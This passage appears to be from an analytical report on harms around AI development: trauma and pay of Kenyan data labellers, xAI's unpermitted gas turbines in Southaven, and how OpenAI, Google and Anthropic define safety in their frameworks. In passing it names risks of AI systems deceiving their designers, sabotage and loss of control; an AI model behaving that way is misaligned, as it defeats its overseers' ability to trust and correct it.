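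Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting, among other things. In March 2023, after Meta decided to close the moderation centre, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes what followed. Meta argued that it had no base in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A judge rejected this and called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases continue. But in February 2026, nearly three years after the second suit began, the employment court again postponed a ruling, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn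 over trauma, exploitation claims*.

In June 2023 the employment court ordered medical, psychiatric and psychological care for the Facebook moderators. The order was interim, made before any trial, and did not cover the people who had worked for OpenAI.

Evidence of illness among OpenAI's labellers comes mainly from their own accounts. In July 2023 a group of them petitioned Kenya's parliament and wrote that the work had given them "severe mental illnesses", including PTSD, depression and insomnia, as quoted by DailyAI. A petition is weaker evidence than a clinical examination, and this one does not show how many of the 36 to 51 workers became ill. It would also be a mistake to apply findings about moderators, who often watch videos, to people who mostly read text. Still, several labellers described similar symptoms to different reporters, and months of reading abusive text could plausibly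 cause them.

The petitioners asked parliament to investigate Sama and its competitors, and to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. They also said that Sama had not properly warned them about the material, according to *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, an article on the petition. OpenAI answered that labelling is challenging work that should be done humanely and by willing people. By then some of the workers were organising. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge describes how he and colleagues from Sama helped form the African Content Moderators Union, which asks for living wages, training and industry-wide labour standards.

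### Data work in 2026

Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenya's data workers often earn just a few dollars a day. A worker on the OpenAI project who took home $1.32 an hour made nearly $12 in a nine-hour shift. The figures cover different jobs, so they don't show that wages have fallen, but they give little sign of improvement.

Koebler met Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. In a second job, he posed as an AI companion and sexted with strangers, switching personas as an algorithm directed. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and eventually stopped doing the work. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements can stop workers from describing their conditions to outsiders,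 perhaps including therapists and reporters who might help.

Some data workers have no regular wage. People who did paid tasks for Remotasks, a platform run by the American company Scale AI, told CBS News that the platform sometimes closed their accounts just before payday. Scale AI said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. Remotasks later shut down abruptly in Kenya and locked its workers out.

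Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop handling sensitive content and concentrate on labelling images for computer vision, but its workers still encountered disturbing material. In early 2026 two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's annotators were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses. The footage showed people in the bathroom, bank cards and pornography, according to HapaKenya (2026). The people filmed were also harmed if they had not expected a stranger in Nairobi to watch.

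Meta ended the contract about two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama then announced that it would lay off 1,108 workers in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Many of the workers may therefore have lost their jobs because the problem was reported, although the timing alone doesn't prove that Meta left for that reason.

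*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. Sama blames the lawsuits, but it had also just lost a contract that supported much of its Nairobi operation. If the moderators win, Sama may have little money left to pay them, so the rulings that allow them to pursue Meta now matter more.

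### Did Sama pay better than the alternatives?

Sama said it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage, and nearly twice as much as other moderation firms in East Africa. Perrigo found that many labellers earned less than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour. Both claims could be accurate, because Kenya has no single minimum wage.

There is a serious economic argument for such work. Kenya has high unemployment, people applied for these jobs, and those who lost them were often worse off. A company that leaves the country because of bad publicity may not help its former workers. If the only choices were this job or no job, some people would reasonably prefer the job.

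But OpenAI could also have afforded higher pay and, presumably, better counselling. At $12.50 an hour, the whole $200,000 would have bought 16,000 hours of work. Raising take-home pay by $2 for each of those hours would have at least doubled the wages Perrigo found, and it would have cost $32,000 before tax. When the story came out, Microsoft was discussing a possible $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

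Higher pay can also compensate workers for a risk only if they know about it. The petitioners say they didn't, and one had joined Sama as a "culture analyst", expecting training and a career. A well-paid and well-informed worker can still be injured, so pay matters more to whether the bargain was fair than to whether the work was safe.

### Can models read the worst text instead?

A model that labelled abusive text reliably would spare people from reading thousands of passages about child abuse, but in 2022 models could do only part of this work. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write examples of self-harm posts because few were publicly available, but people still labelled or checked them. When the researchers added a large quantity of generated text with automatic labels and no human check, the classifier got worse.

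The researchers had more success with a simpler kind of synthetic data. Early versions of the classifier had treated the words "black women" as hateful. To train it to classify the whole statement, they filled sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with the names of groups and of objects. Adding 69,000 such examples raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But the sentences were mild, so they could not replace the graphic text that had disturbed the workers in Nairobi.

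Developers have since used models for more of this labelling, including for the filters built by Anthropic and by Maini and colleagues. They can now build a useful filter for English text in a well-defined category with far less human reading than OpenAI needed in 2021.

Using models instead of people to label harmful content is less reliable where filters already fail, such as on hate speech in Hindi and Arabic or demeaning pictures of disabled people, because a model can't reliably label harms it doesn't recognise. Better protection for Hausa speakers, for instance, would probably require some Hausa speakers to read messages about suicide. A separate suit over Facebook's role in Ethiopia's civil war raises the same conflict. The petitioners want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the local languages, which would mean more people doing the work that led Motaung and his colleagues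 to sue.

People also keep finding new ways to misuse chatbots, so developers must keep updating their filters. Hao expected in 2023 that demand for this labour would grow. The pornography that Asia annotated and the footage from Meta's glasses show that workers still view this kind of material, especially images and video, although neither case shows how much of that work is used to train safety filters.

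Replacing the workers would end both their exposure and their wages. A developer that automates the labelling of the worst passages and keeps people for checking and for difficult languages would avoid most of the harm and cut fewer jobs. It would also have to pay those people well and limit how much they read, because a small group that sees only the hardest cases could have a worse job than the large group had before.

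### Is labour law the right remedy?

A defender of the narrow definition can argue that this case is about employment. Low pay, missing warnings and inadequate counselling are familiar problems, and courts and labour inspectors know more about them than engineers who test chatbots. Calling them "AI safety" would not give any worker an enforceable right. Kenya's courts have already shown that employment law can apply to a foreign company that uses a contractor, which many people would have expected to be the harder problem.

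This is a good argument in principle, but labour law has worked slowly here. Nothias describes how Meta challenged the court's jurisdiction, which led to long exchanges about technicalities, and how mediation with the moderators failed. The moderators' lawyer accused the companies of buying time. In December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

Kenya's government also has reasons not to be strict. A group of 35 technology workers is challenging a bill that they say puts foreign investment ahead of their rights. Their petition, as reported by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The workers also say a parliamentary leader confirmed that companies had threatened to withdraw their investments. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*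 that the government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. If countries compete for this work by weakening protection, a client can move to the country with the fewest legal requirements.

A broader definition of AI safety would not necessarily have helped the labellers, because a company could adopt one and still leave their health to a contractor. But OpenAI decided what the workers read and what it paid for their time, and it could have required limits on exposure and proper psychological care in the contract. Labour law should enforce such conditions, but a developer can set them without waiting for a court. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants Kenya to regulate outsourcing more tightly and to secure compensation for data workers, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

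Whether the case belongs under "AI safety" or "employment" depends partly on how risks are categorised, and at least one published risk list already has a category for declining job quality. OpenAI could truthfully say that the classifier made ChatGPT safer for its users, and the workers that making it was unsafe for them. Okinyi seems to hold both views. He told the Journal that he was proud to have helped keep ChatGPT safe, but wondered whether what he gave was worth what he received.

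### The four questions

The people harmed were data workers, and in Okinyi's case the damage also reached his family.

The workers were harmed by the text that OpenAI sent to Sama to train the filter and by the conditions in which they read it, rather than by ChatGPT's output.

No filter on ChatGPT could have spared these workers from reading abusive text, because they were still producing the labelled examples the filter needed. A more accurate filter might have required them to read more. Classifiers can now spare people some of the worst material, but only in languages and categories where they are already reliable.

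Kenya's parliament received the labellers' petition in July 2023, and the country's employment court is handling related claims by Facebook's moderators. The court has ordered care for the moderators and allowed them to pursue claims against Meta, but by February 2026 it had not brought their case to trial. Sama, which employed both groups, began liquidating nine months later.

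## The gas turbines that power Grok's data centre

The people of Southaven, a Mississippi town just south of Memphis, live beside a power plant that xAI built to run Grok. Unlike the labellers in Nairobi, who applied for their jobs, they did not choose to be involved, and some may never have used the chatbot.

In April 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the companies installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 and ran them without an air permit. The turbines supply Colossus 2, a data centre about a mile away in Tennessee, and can generate at least 495 megawatts, enough for about 400,000 homes. No court has yet decided whether the companies broke the law.

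### What the turbines could emit

The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog, and formaldehyde causes cancer.

These figures are the plant's potential emissions, which air pollution law generally calculates as if a plant ran at full capacity all year. Any plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and needs a stricter permit. Actual emissions may have been lower. A thermal image from 31 October 2025 showed that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site were running.

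The plaintiffs call the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area. Their comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the plant's potential emissions against the 743 tons that the next-largest source actually emitted in a year. Still, the plant would rank second only if it emitted less than half its potential.

xAI kept adding turbines. A satellite photograph showed 33 on the day the NAACP sued. The state regulator later counted 46, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*, and court filings gave 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By October the plaintiffs' lawyers put the potential at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

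Much of this pollution seems to have been avoidable. In March 2026 Mississippi gave MZX Tech a permit for a separate, permanent plant on the same site, with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1,200 megawatts. The permit limits nitrogen oxides to 423 tons a year, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt, compared with 3.4 for the 27 temporary turbines. Selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, can cut these emissions by 90% or more, but it takes time to fit and xAI was in a hurry. Only the 14 smallest of the temporary turbines had it.

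### A power plant on trailers

On 25 July 2025 xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans and said it could run the turbines without permits. Four days later the department agreed in a two-paragraph letter. The department called the turbines "mobile", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because each would stay on site for less than 12 months.

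xAI relies on this letter, and the defence isn't frivolous. A company that asks its regulator whether it needs a permit, and receives a written no, has some reason to think it is obeying the law.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) disputes both parts of the exemption. Mississippi exempts mobile sources, a category meant for things like cars, trains and construction equipment. But federal rules treat a gas turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The smallest model in Southaven is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI put its turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources.

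The NAACP argues that there is no exemption for "temporary" turbines. Mississippi's rules mention facilities that stay briefly at one site, but only to explain how the state can give them a permit that covers several places.

The 12-month condition wasn't kept either. On 30 July 2026 the department agreed a retirement schedule that lets 13 turbines run past the original deadline, three of them by up to five months, News From The States reported. xAI expects to finish the permanent plant early in 2027, according to DeSoto County News.

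### The government tries to end the case

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when the authorities haven't done so. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's suit and then dismiss it. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, sets out the department's two main arguments. The first is that the government becomes a plaintiff once it joins a suit, and a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant has filed an answer. The second is that the Constitution gives the executive branch the job of enforcing federal law, so private plaintiffs can't continue once the executive objects.

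xAI's legal defence included a national security claim. The company told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported dismissing the NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines. The head of the EPA joined the effort in July, six months after the agency had described such turbines as stationary (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

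On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would give the government the power to end it, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the NAACP. The order does not decide whether xAI violated pollution law, as the Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) notes. Within days the department filed its own claim, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

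On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP may sue, that citizen suits are constitutional because the plaintiffs seek a remedy for harm to themselves, and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said that view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

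The second ruling seriously weakens xAI's main defence, but the NAACP still has to prove what the companies did. The regulator's letter might also persuade the court to set a lower penalty. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasts a year. Reeves puts xAI's investment in Mississippi data centres at $20 billion, so the maximum penalty for one year-long violation would add about 0.2% to the cost.

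An order to stop the turbines or fit catalysts would matter more. The NAACP asked for an emergency order in May, and its lawyers expected a decision within six weeks, according to Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven*. In October, Earthjustice still described the plant as operating.

### Who lives nearby

The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Nine schools and at least ten church congregations are within three miles. About 39% of Southaven's residents are Black, and more than half of neighbouring Horn Lake's are.

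Stephanie Norvell lives less than a mile from the turbines. She and her husband have survived cancer and have heart conditions, and she worries about what she breathes while gardening or grilling on her deck. Another couple, five and a half miles away, told the NAACP's lawyers that they invite relatives over less often and have discussed leaving a house that has been in the family for more than 20 years.

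These statements are good evidence of fear and changed habits, which can be enough to give someone the right to sue. They don't show that the turbines have made anyone ill. Noise is easier to connect to the plant. A nurse who lives within a mile of it wears earplugs at night. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a separate suit by other residents, who claim the noise has lowered the value of their homes.

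Hundreds of people came to a public hearing in February 2026 to oppose the permanent plant. Regulators approved it unanimously three weeks later. Angie Davis, whose daughter's family lives next to the site, told the Mississippi Free Press that "now people have given up, it seems like".

### Disputed air data

The best-known measurements come from Memphis, where xAI ran up to 35 turbines at its first data centre, Colossus 1, also initially without permits. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen 3%, but peak levels immediately around the data centre had risen 79%.

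Other findings were more reassuring. Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis modelled the turbines' effects and found no threat to local air quality, provided that xAI's figures were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*. The Mainstream (2025) reports that two days of monitoring in June 2025 matched the model's predictions. The city's tests also found no dangerous pollution, although 512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests* notes that people questioned the methods.

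These results conflict less than they seem to. A plant can barely change average pollution and still cause hours of high pollution when the wind is unfavourable, and two days of monitoring could easily miss them. But peaks also depend on the weather and on a small number of readings, so the 79% doesn't prove that the turbines were responsible. Neither result is strong evidence about Southaven, which has different turbines and different neighbours.

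Most published estimates for Southaven come from models of the permanent plant. MZX Tech's own modelling, which the plaintiffs emphasise, projected that the plant's pollution would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometres away. Those levels are screening thresholds that trigger closer study, and pollution can exceed them without making the air unsafe. To get a permit, the company also has to show that the plant won't push the area's air past national standards.

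A study released by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) estimated the permanent plant's health damages at tens of millions of dollars. The blog Live in the Future gives the range as $30 million to $44 million a year. The law centre commissioned the study and also represents the NAACP, which is a reason for caution. But the 27 temporary turbines could emit four times the nitrogen oxide that the permanent plant's permit allows, so their health damages could well be higher than the plant's.

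The area's air was already poor. The American Lung Association gave the counties on both sides of the state line an "F" for ozone in 2026, and the NAACP says monitors there have recorded levels above the federal standard for several years. However, the Mississippi county is still officially classified as meeting that standard.

### A small figure per prompt

AI companies usually discuss energy use per question. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. The figure is more than a year old, and xAI's models and computers differ from Google's, so it is only a rough guide to how much energy a Grok prompt uses.

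Suppose the 27 turbines ran at full load all year:

495 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.34 million megawatt-hours, or 4.34 trillion watt-hours

4.34 trillion watt-hours ÷ 0.24 watt-hours per prompt ≈ 18 trillion prompts

That would be nearly 50 billion prompts a day, or about six for every person on Earth. Grok surely answers far fewer. Either the turbines run well below full load, or most of the electricity goes to other uses, such as training new models, which Google's figure leaves out. Long reasoning and image generation can also use much more electricity than a typical text prompt. A company can therefore publish an accurate figure per prompt that accounts for only a small part of the fuel its power plant burns.

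Spread over 18 trillion prompts, 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides comes to about 85 micrograms each, too little for any user to notice. But the users are scattered around the world, while the turbines release all of the exhaust at one site in Southaven.

The energy figure also leaves out how a company generates its electricity. At the permanent plant's emission limit, the same prompt would still use 0.24 watt-hours but would release only about 9 micrograms of nitrogen oxides. Halving the energy per prompt would improve Southaven's air only if xAI then burned less gas. The company could instead answer twice as many prompts or train a larger model.

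The energy figure per prompt can help someone judge whether asking a chatbot for a recipe wastes energy, but it's of little use to someone deciding whether to buy a house in Southaven.

### Is this a job for air law?

The turbines would give off the same exhaust if they powered a steelworks. A defender of a narrow definition of AI safety can argue that this is ordinary industrial pollution, and that air law already has much of what AI safety lacks. It sets numerical limits, requires the best available equipment, and makes companies model the effects before they build. It also lets the public comment and neighbours sue. Like the judge in the Workday case, Brown could rule without deciding what "AI safety" means.

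François and colleagues left open whether car safety should include exhaust fumes. In the United States, one agency regulates crash safety and another regulates exhaust, and few people think merging them would make drivers or pedestrians better off.

xAI and Mississippi take the deference to air law a step further. xAI argues that the NAACP wants to interfere with the decisions of the bodies that Congress put in charge of the Act, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). The state calls the suit a threat to its ability to regulate its own environment, as Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*, reports. Reeves adds that the data centres will bring thousands of jobs and that shutting off the turbines would disrupt the state's economy.

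The jobs are a real benefit, and some will presumably go to people who live near the plant. But the permanent plant's permit shows that xAI could have run the data centre with less pollution if it had fitted more catalysts first and opened later.

The argument about interference also weakens the claim that air law already deals with the harm. A law protects people only if someone enforces it. Here the state exempted the turbines and the head of the federal agency backed an attempt to end the suit, which left enforcement to residents and a civil rights group. If the government had won on 19 October, the residents and the group would have lost the power to enforce the law. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes that nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar provision for citizen suits.

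Legal action has also been slow. xAI's first turbines arrived in August 2025, and the temporary fleet may be gone before a court decides whether it was legal. A judgment could still bring penalties and would be a warning to other companies, but it would come after people nearby had already breathed the exhaust.

A broader definition of AI safety would probably not have fixed any of this. It might have led someone at xAI to ask about the turbines before they were running, but, as with the labellers, a company could also adopt the definition and change nothing. In court, the connection with AI worked against the neighbours, because the government's case for ending the suit rested partly on Grok's value to the military, an argument that would have been harder to make for a steelworks.

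Some official risk lists include environmental harm. A developer could publish the location and emissions of its power plants alongside its per-prompt figures. Publishing this information would help residents whether the company classed it as safety or environmental information.

The objection therefore seems mostly right. Southaven needs air pollution laws that are enforced on time, and redefining "AI safety" is a poor substitute. The charge of misleading the public is also weak here, since a person who reads that a chatbot is safe is unlikely to take it as a promise about gas turbines. That charge would be stronger if a company told a town that its AI was safe for everyone who lived there.

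### The four questions

The people at risk are neighbours, including children at nearby schools and people who already have heart or lung disease.

The harm comes from generating electricity for the data centre, and it would be the same whatever Grok wrote.

No content filter or refusal could have prevented the turbines' pollution. The restrictions that xAI added after Grok's image scandal did not improve the air in Southaven, and running extra classifiers uses slightly more electricity. Catalysts on the larger turbines could have removed most of their nitrogen oxides.

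Mississippi's regulator acted first and exempted the turbines. About 15 months after the first ones arrived, a federal court rejected the argument that they were a "mobile source" and let the neighbours' case proceed. The court has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

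## How three AI companies write about safety

Better filters could not have helped the labellers in Nairobi or the people living beside the turbines in Southaven. AI companies might still count such harms as part of safety, and anyone can check their public documents to find out. *What is Safety?* (2026) examines 75 of these documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. De, Lima and Zou conclude that the companies present themselves as the natural guardians of AI safety but leave it unclear who is accountable for actual harm.

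### How the researchers chose and read the documents

De and colleagues chose the companies by chatbot market share, but dropped Microsoft because most of its documents were written for business customers. They searched each company's website for the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They collected the top 25 results per company, leaving out duplicates, marketing and anything written by outsiders. Of the 75 documents, 38 were updates on topics like policy changes, 28 were opinion pieces and 9 were help pages or research. They stopped collecting in July 2025.

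Their method, critical discourse analysis, is a kind of close reading that treats language as a way of exercising power. The analyst looks at what the writer claims and leaves out, whom the writer presents as an expert, and whom the writer expects to act. Two of the researchers drafted labels, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and revised them after each had tried them on a few documents from every company. One researcher then applied the labels to all 75 documents. Further labels recorded how the companies wrote, including their metaphors.

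### Shared responsibility, unclear accountability

De and colleagues separate responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. They found that the companies wrote a great deal about responsibility. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Google placed companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". The companies also said that users should follow the rules, report problems and avoid trusting a chatbot too much, and that governments should provide clear guidance. The researchers found much less about who would face consequences if these efforts failed.

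As the labellers in Nairobi found, two companies can share responsibility and leave an injured worker with nobody who accepts the blame.

The companies welcomed some regulation but wanted it limited. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible". Google warned that badly designed liability law might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety", and it preferred self-regulation, or regulation shared with governments, in the vast majority of cases. It also wrote that leaving companies to set the standards for the most transformative uses "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues read this concession as a way for Google to keep its authority over everything else, but the wording is equally consistent with a sincere limit on the company's own power.

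The companies named risks ranging from bias and misinformation to biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their designers. They described safety as an endless cycle of testing, release, monitoring and correction. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", OpenAI wrote. De and colleagues argue that such statements excuse failures in advance. The statements are also true, since tests of single messages could not have shown how ChatGPT would behave after months of conversation with one teenager.

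Anthropic compared its testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. The comparison is too favorable to the AI industry, because an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, whereas Anthropic's own safety framework is voluntary.

OpenAI also wrote that everyone affected by AI "should have a significant say in how AI develops further". De and colleagues argue that companies use this language of participation while keeping the power to set priorities. Some of the participation is real. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But Adam Raine used GPT-4o, and helping a company find faults doesn't give testers, let alone users' families, a vote on the release.

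### What close reading can't establish

The study interprets language, so it can show which themes recur and whom the companies present as experts, but not how carefully a company tests its models or how many people those models harm. A company could write well about accountability and treat its contractors badly, or the other way round. De and colleagues acknowledge that they used only public documents, that their readings can't be generalised, and that learning how audiences respond would require other methods. They also didn't compare the companies with other organisations, such as banks and hospitals, which probably present themselves as competent and caring too.

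The researchers' main findings don't include the pay of data workers or the electricity that data centres use. This is weak evidence that the companies ignore those subjects, because the search words did not include "labour", "jobs" or "energy", and a sustainability report might not appear in the first 25 results. The researchers do quote one passage that mentions data workers, in which Google writes that it involves "human raters to evaluate AI models". The raters appear there as people who help make AI safe for others, with no mention of their own safety.

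Some of the documents were also old by 2025. In one that the researchers quote often, OpenAI calls GPT-4 "our latest model". Current policies that require the company to act are a better guide to what it treats as safety.

### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when a model is too dangerous to release or even to develop further, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, and the company has revised it repeatedly.

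| Framework | Main risks | How severe the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up its own improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
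| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems |

None of these lists includes data workers, power plants, job losses or bias. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible route to the harm, a way to measure the relevant capability, and a severe outcome as defined in the table. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

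Biased hiring software fails at least two of these conditions. Researchers can measure the bias with matched CVs, but it doesn't kill thousands of people, and employers discriminated long before 2021. Turbine exhaust fails for similar reasons. The "net new" condition makes sense for a company deciding which dangers only AI developers can prevent. But it also excludes old harms that AI makes more common, unless the change in scale or cost is large enough to count as new.

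Harm to ChatGPT users in mental crisis comes closer to meeting OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. According to estimates from October 2025, about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If the chatbot contributed to grave injury or death for one in 500 of them, which nobody has shown, the 2,400 people affected would be enough to meet the definition. The harm would also have to count as new, which is debatable. The Governance Framework's threshold of 50 deaths is lower but applies to a single incident, so 60 deaths after 60 separate conversations would not meet it.

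OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how much these conditions matter. The first version of its Preparedness Framework included persuasion, with a top threshold for content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company dropped the category in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and finds it unconvincing. A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again, in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. That framework sets no measurable levels for manipulation, because OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

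Google DeepMind has had a framework for severe risks since 2024. In the documents that De and colleagues collected, Google discussed bias and misinformation alongside deceptive AI, often under the heading of responsibility. It wrote that it takes feedback from "representatives of affected communities". Google describes the problem more broadly than the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks do, but this description does not commit it to stopping a release because of these harms.

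### Where workers, energy, jobs and bias appear

The frameworks are only part of what the companies publish. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and addresses other concerns in its usage policy and research on societal impacts. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold.

A usage policy sets rules for customers. It can forbid an employer from using a chatbot to discriminate openly, or a user from making sexual images of a stranger. A company that relies on its usage policy to address all harms short of catastrophe therefore covers much of what its customers might do wrong. But the policy can't protect a data labeller from a contractor's quotas or a town from exhaust, because customers don't cause those harms.

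Model reports, which companies publish with new models, mostly describe how the model behaves. They cover some less-than-catastrophic harms to users, such as self-harm. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish the framework's test results with each major release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers a model's path from research through internal use to public release, and describes protections such as sandboxes (closed computer environments), alignment tests, blocking and monitoring. These protect people from the model but don't address the labelling and electricity that go into making it.

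Companies tend to publish work on jobs as economic research and work on energy as sustainability. Google, for example, presents its estimate of the energy used by a Gemini prompt as environmental information. A reader who looks only at pages marked "safety" will therefore underestimate what the companies disclose. But disclosure is a modest step, because it doesn't commit a company to reducing anything.

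The safety frameworks consider job replacement in one unusual case. One test for Anthropic's threshold on automated research is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company treats this as dangerous because AI might then advance too fast to control. The threshold is not meant to protect the researchers' jobs, and replacing a call centre's staff would not trigger it.

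### Does the label change who is accountable?

Inside a company, what the safety policy covers can affect which concerns delay a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model crosses a high threshold in one of the tracked categories, the company must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. An OpenAI employee worried about labellers' health could raise the matter elsewhere, but would have no grounds under the framework for delaying a release. Anthropic's employees have a formal channel, widened in 2026, for reporting breaches of the company's scaling policy, with protection against retaliation.

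The label can also determine what a company must report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes procedures for telling the authorities about "critical safety incidents" as California's law defines them. That law wouldn't require a company to report an incident outside the definition, even if it were serious.

The label has mattered much less in court, since the cases against Workday, Meta and xAI went ahead under other laws. Official risk lists might give such labels more legal force, depending on what the lists include.

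OpenAI describes itself as "committed to keeping powerful AI safe and broadly beneficial", while its strictest release rules cover three kinds of severe risk. It lists the three categories on the first page of its framework, and Anthropic is just as open about the limits of its policy. The suits over what OpenAI told the public concern statements that parents were far more likely to see than either company's framework. If the companies mislead anyone about the scope of safety, they probably do it by promising more in their broad slogans than in their policies.

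### The case for a few measurable thresholds

The companies have a good argument for keeping the frameworks short, since outsiders can check a specific commitment but not a vague one, such as a promise to benefit humanity. An early version of Anthropic's policy required new tests of its models every three months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Anyone could see that this loosened the commitment because the original policy had specified an interval.

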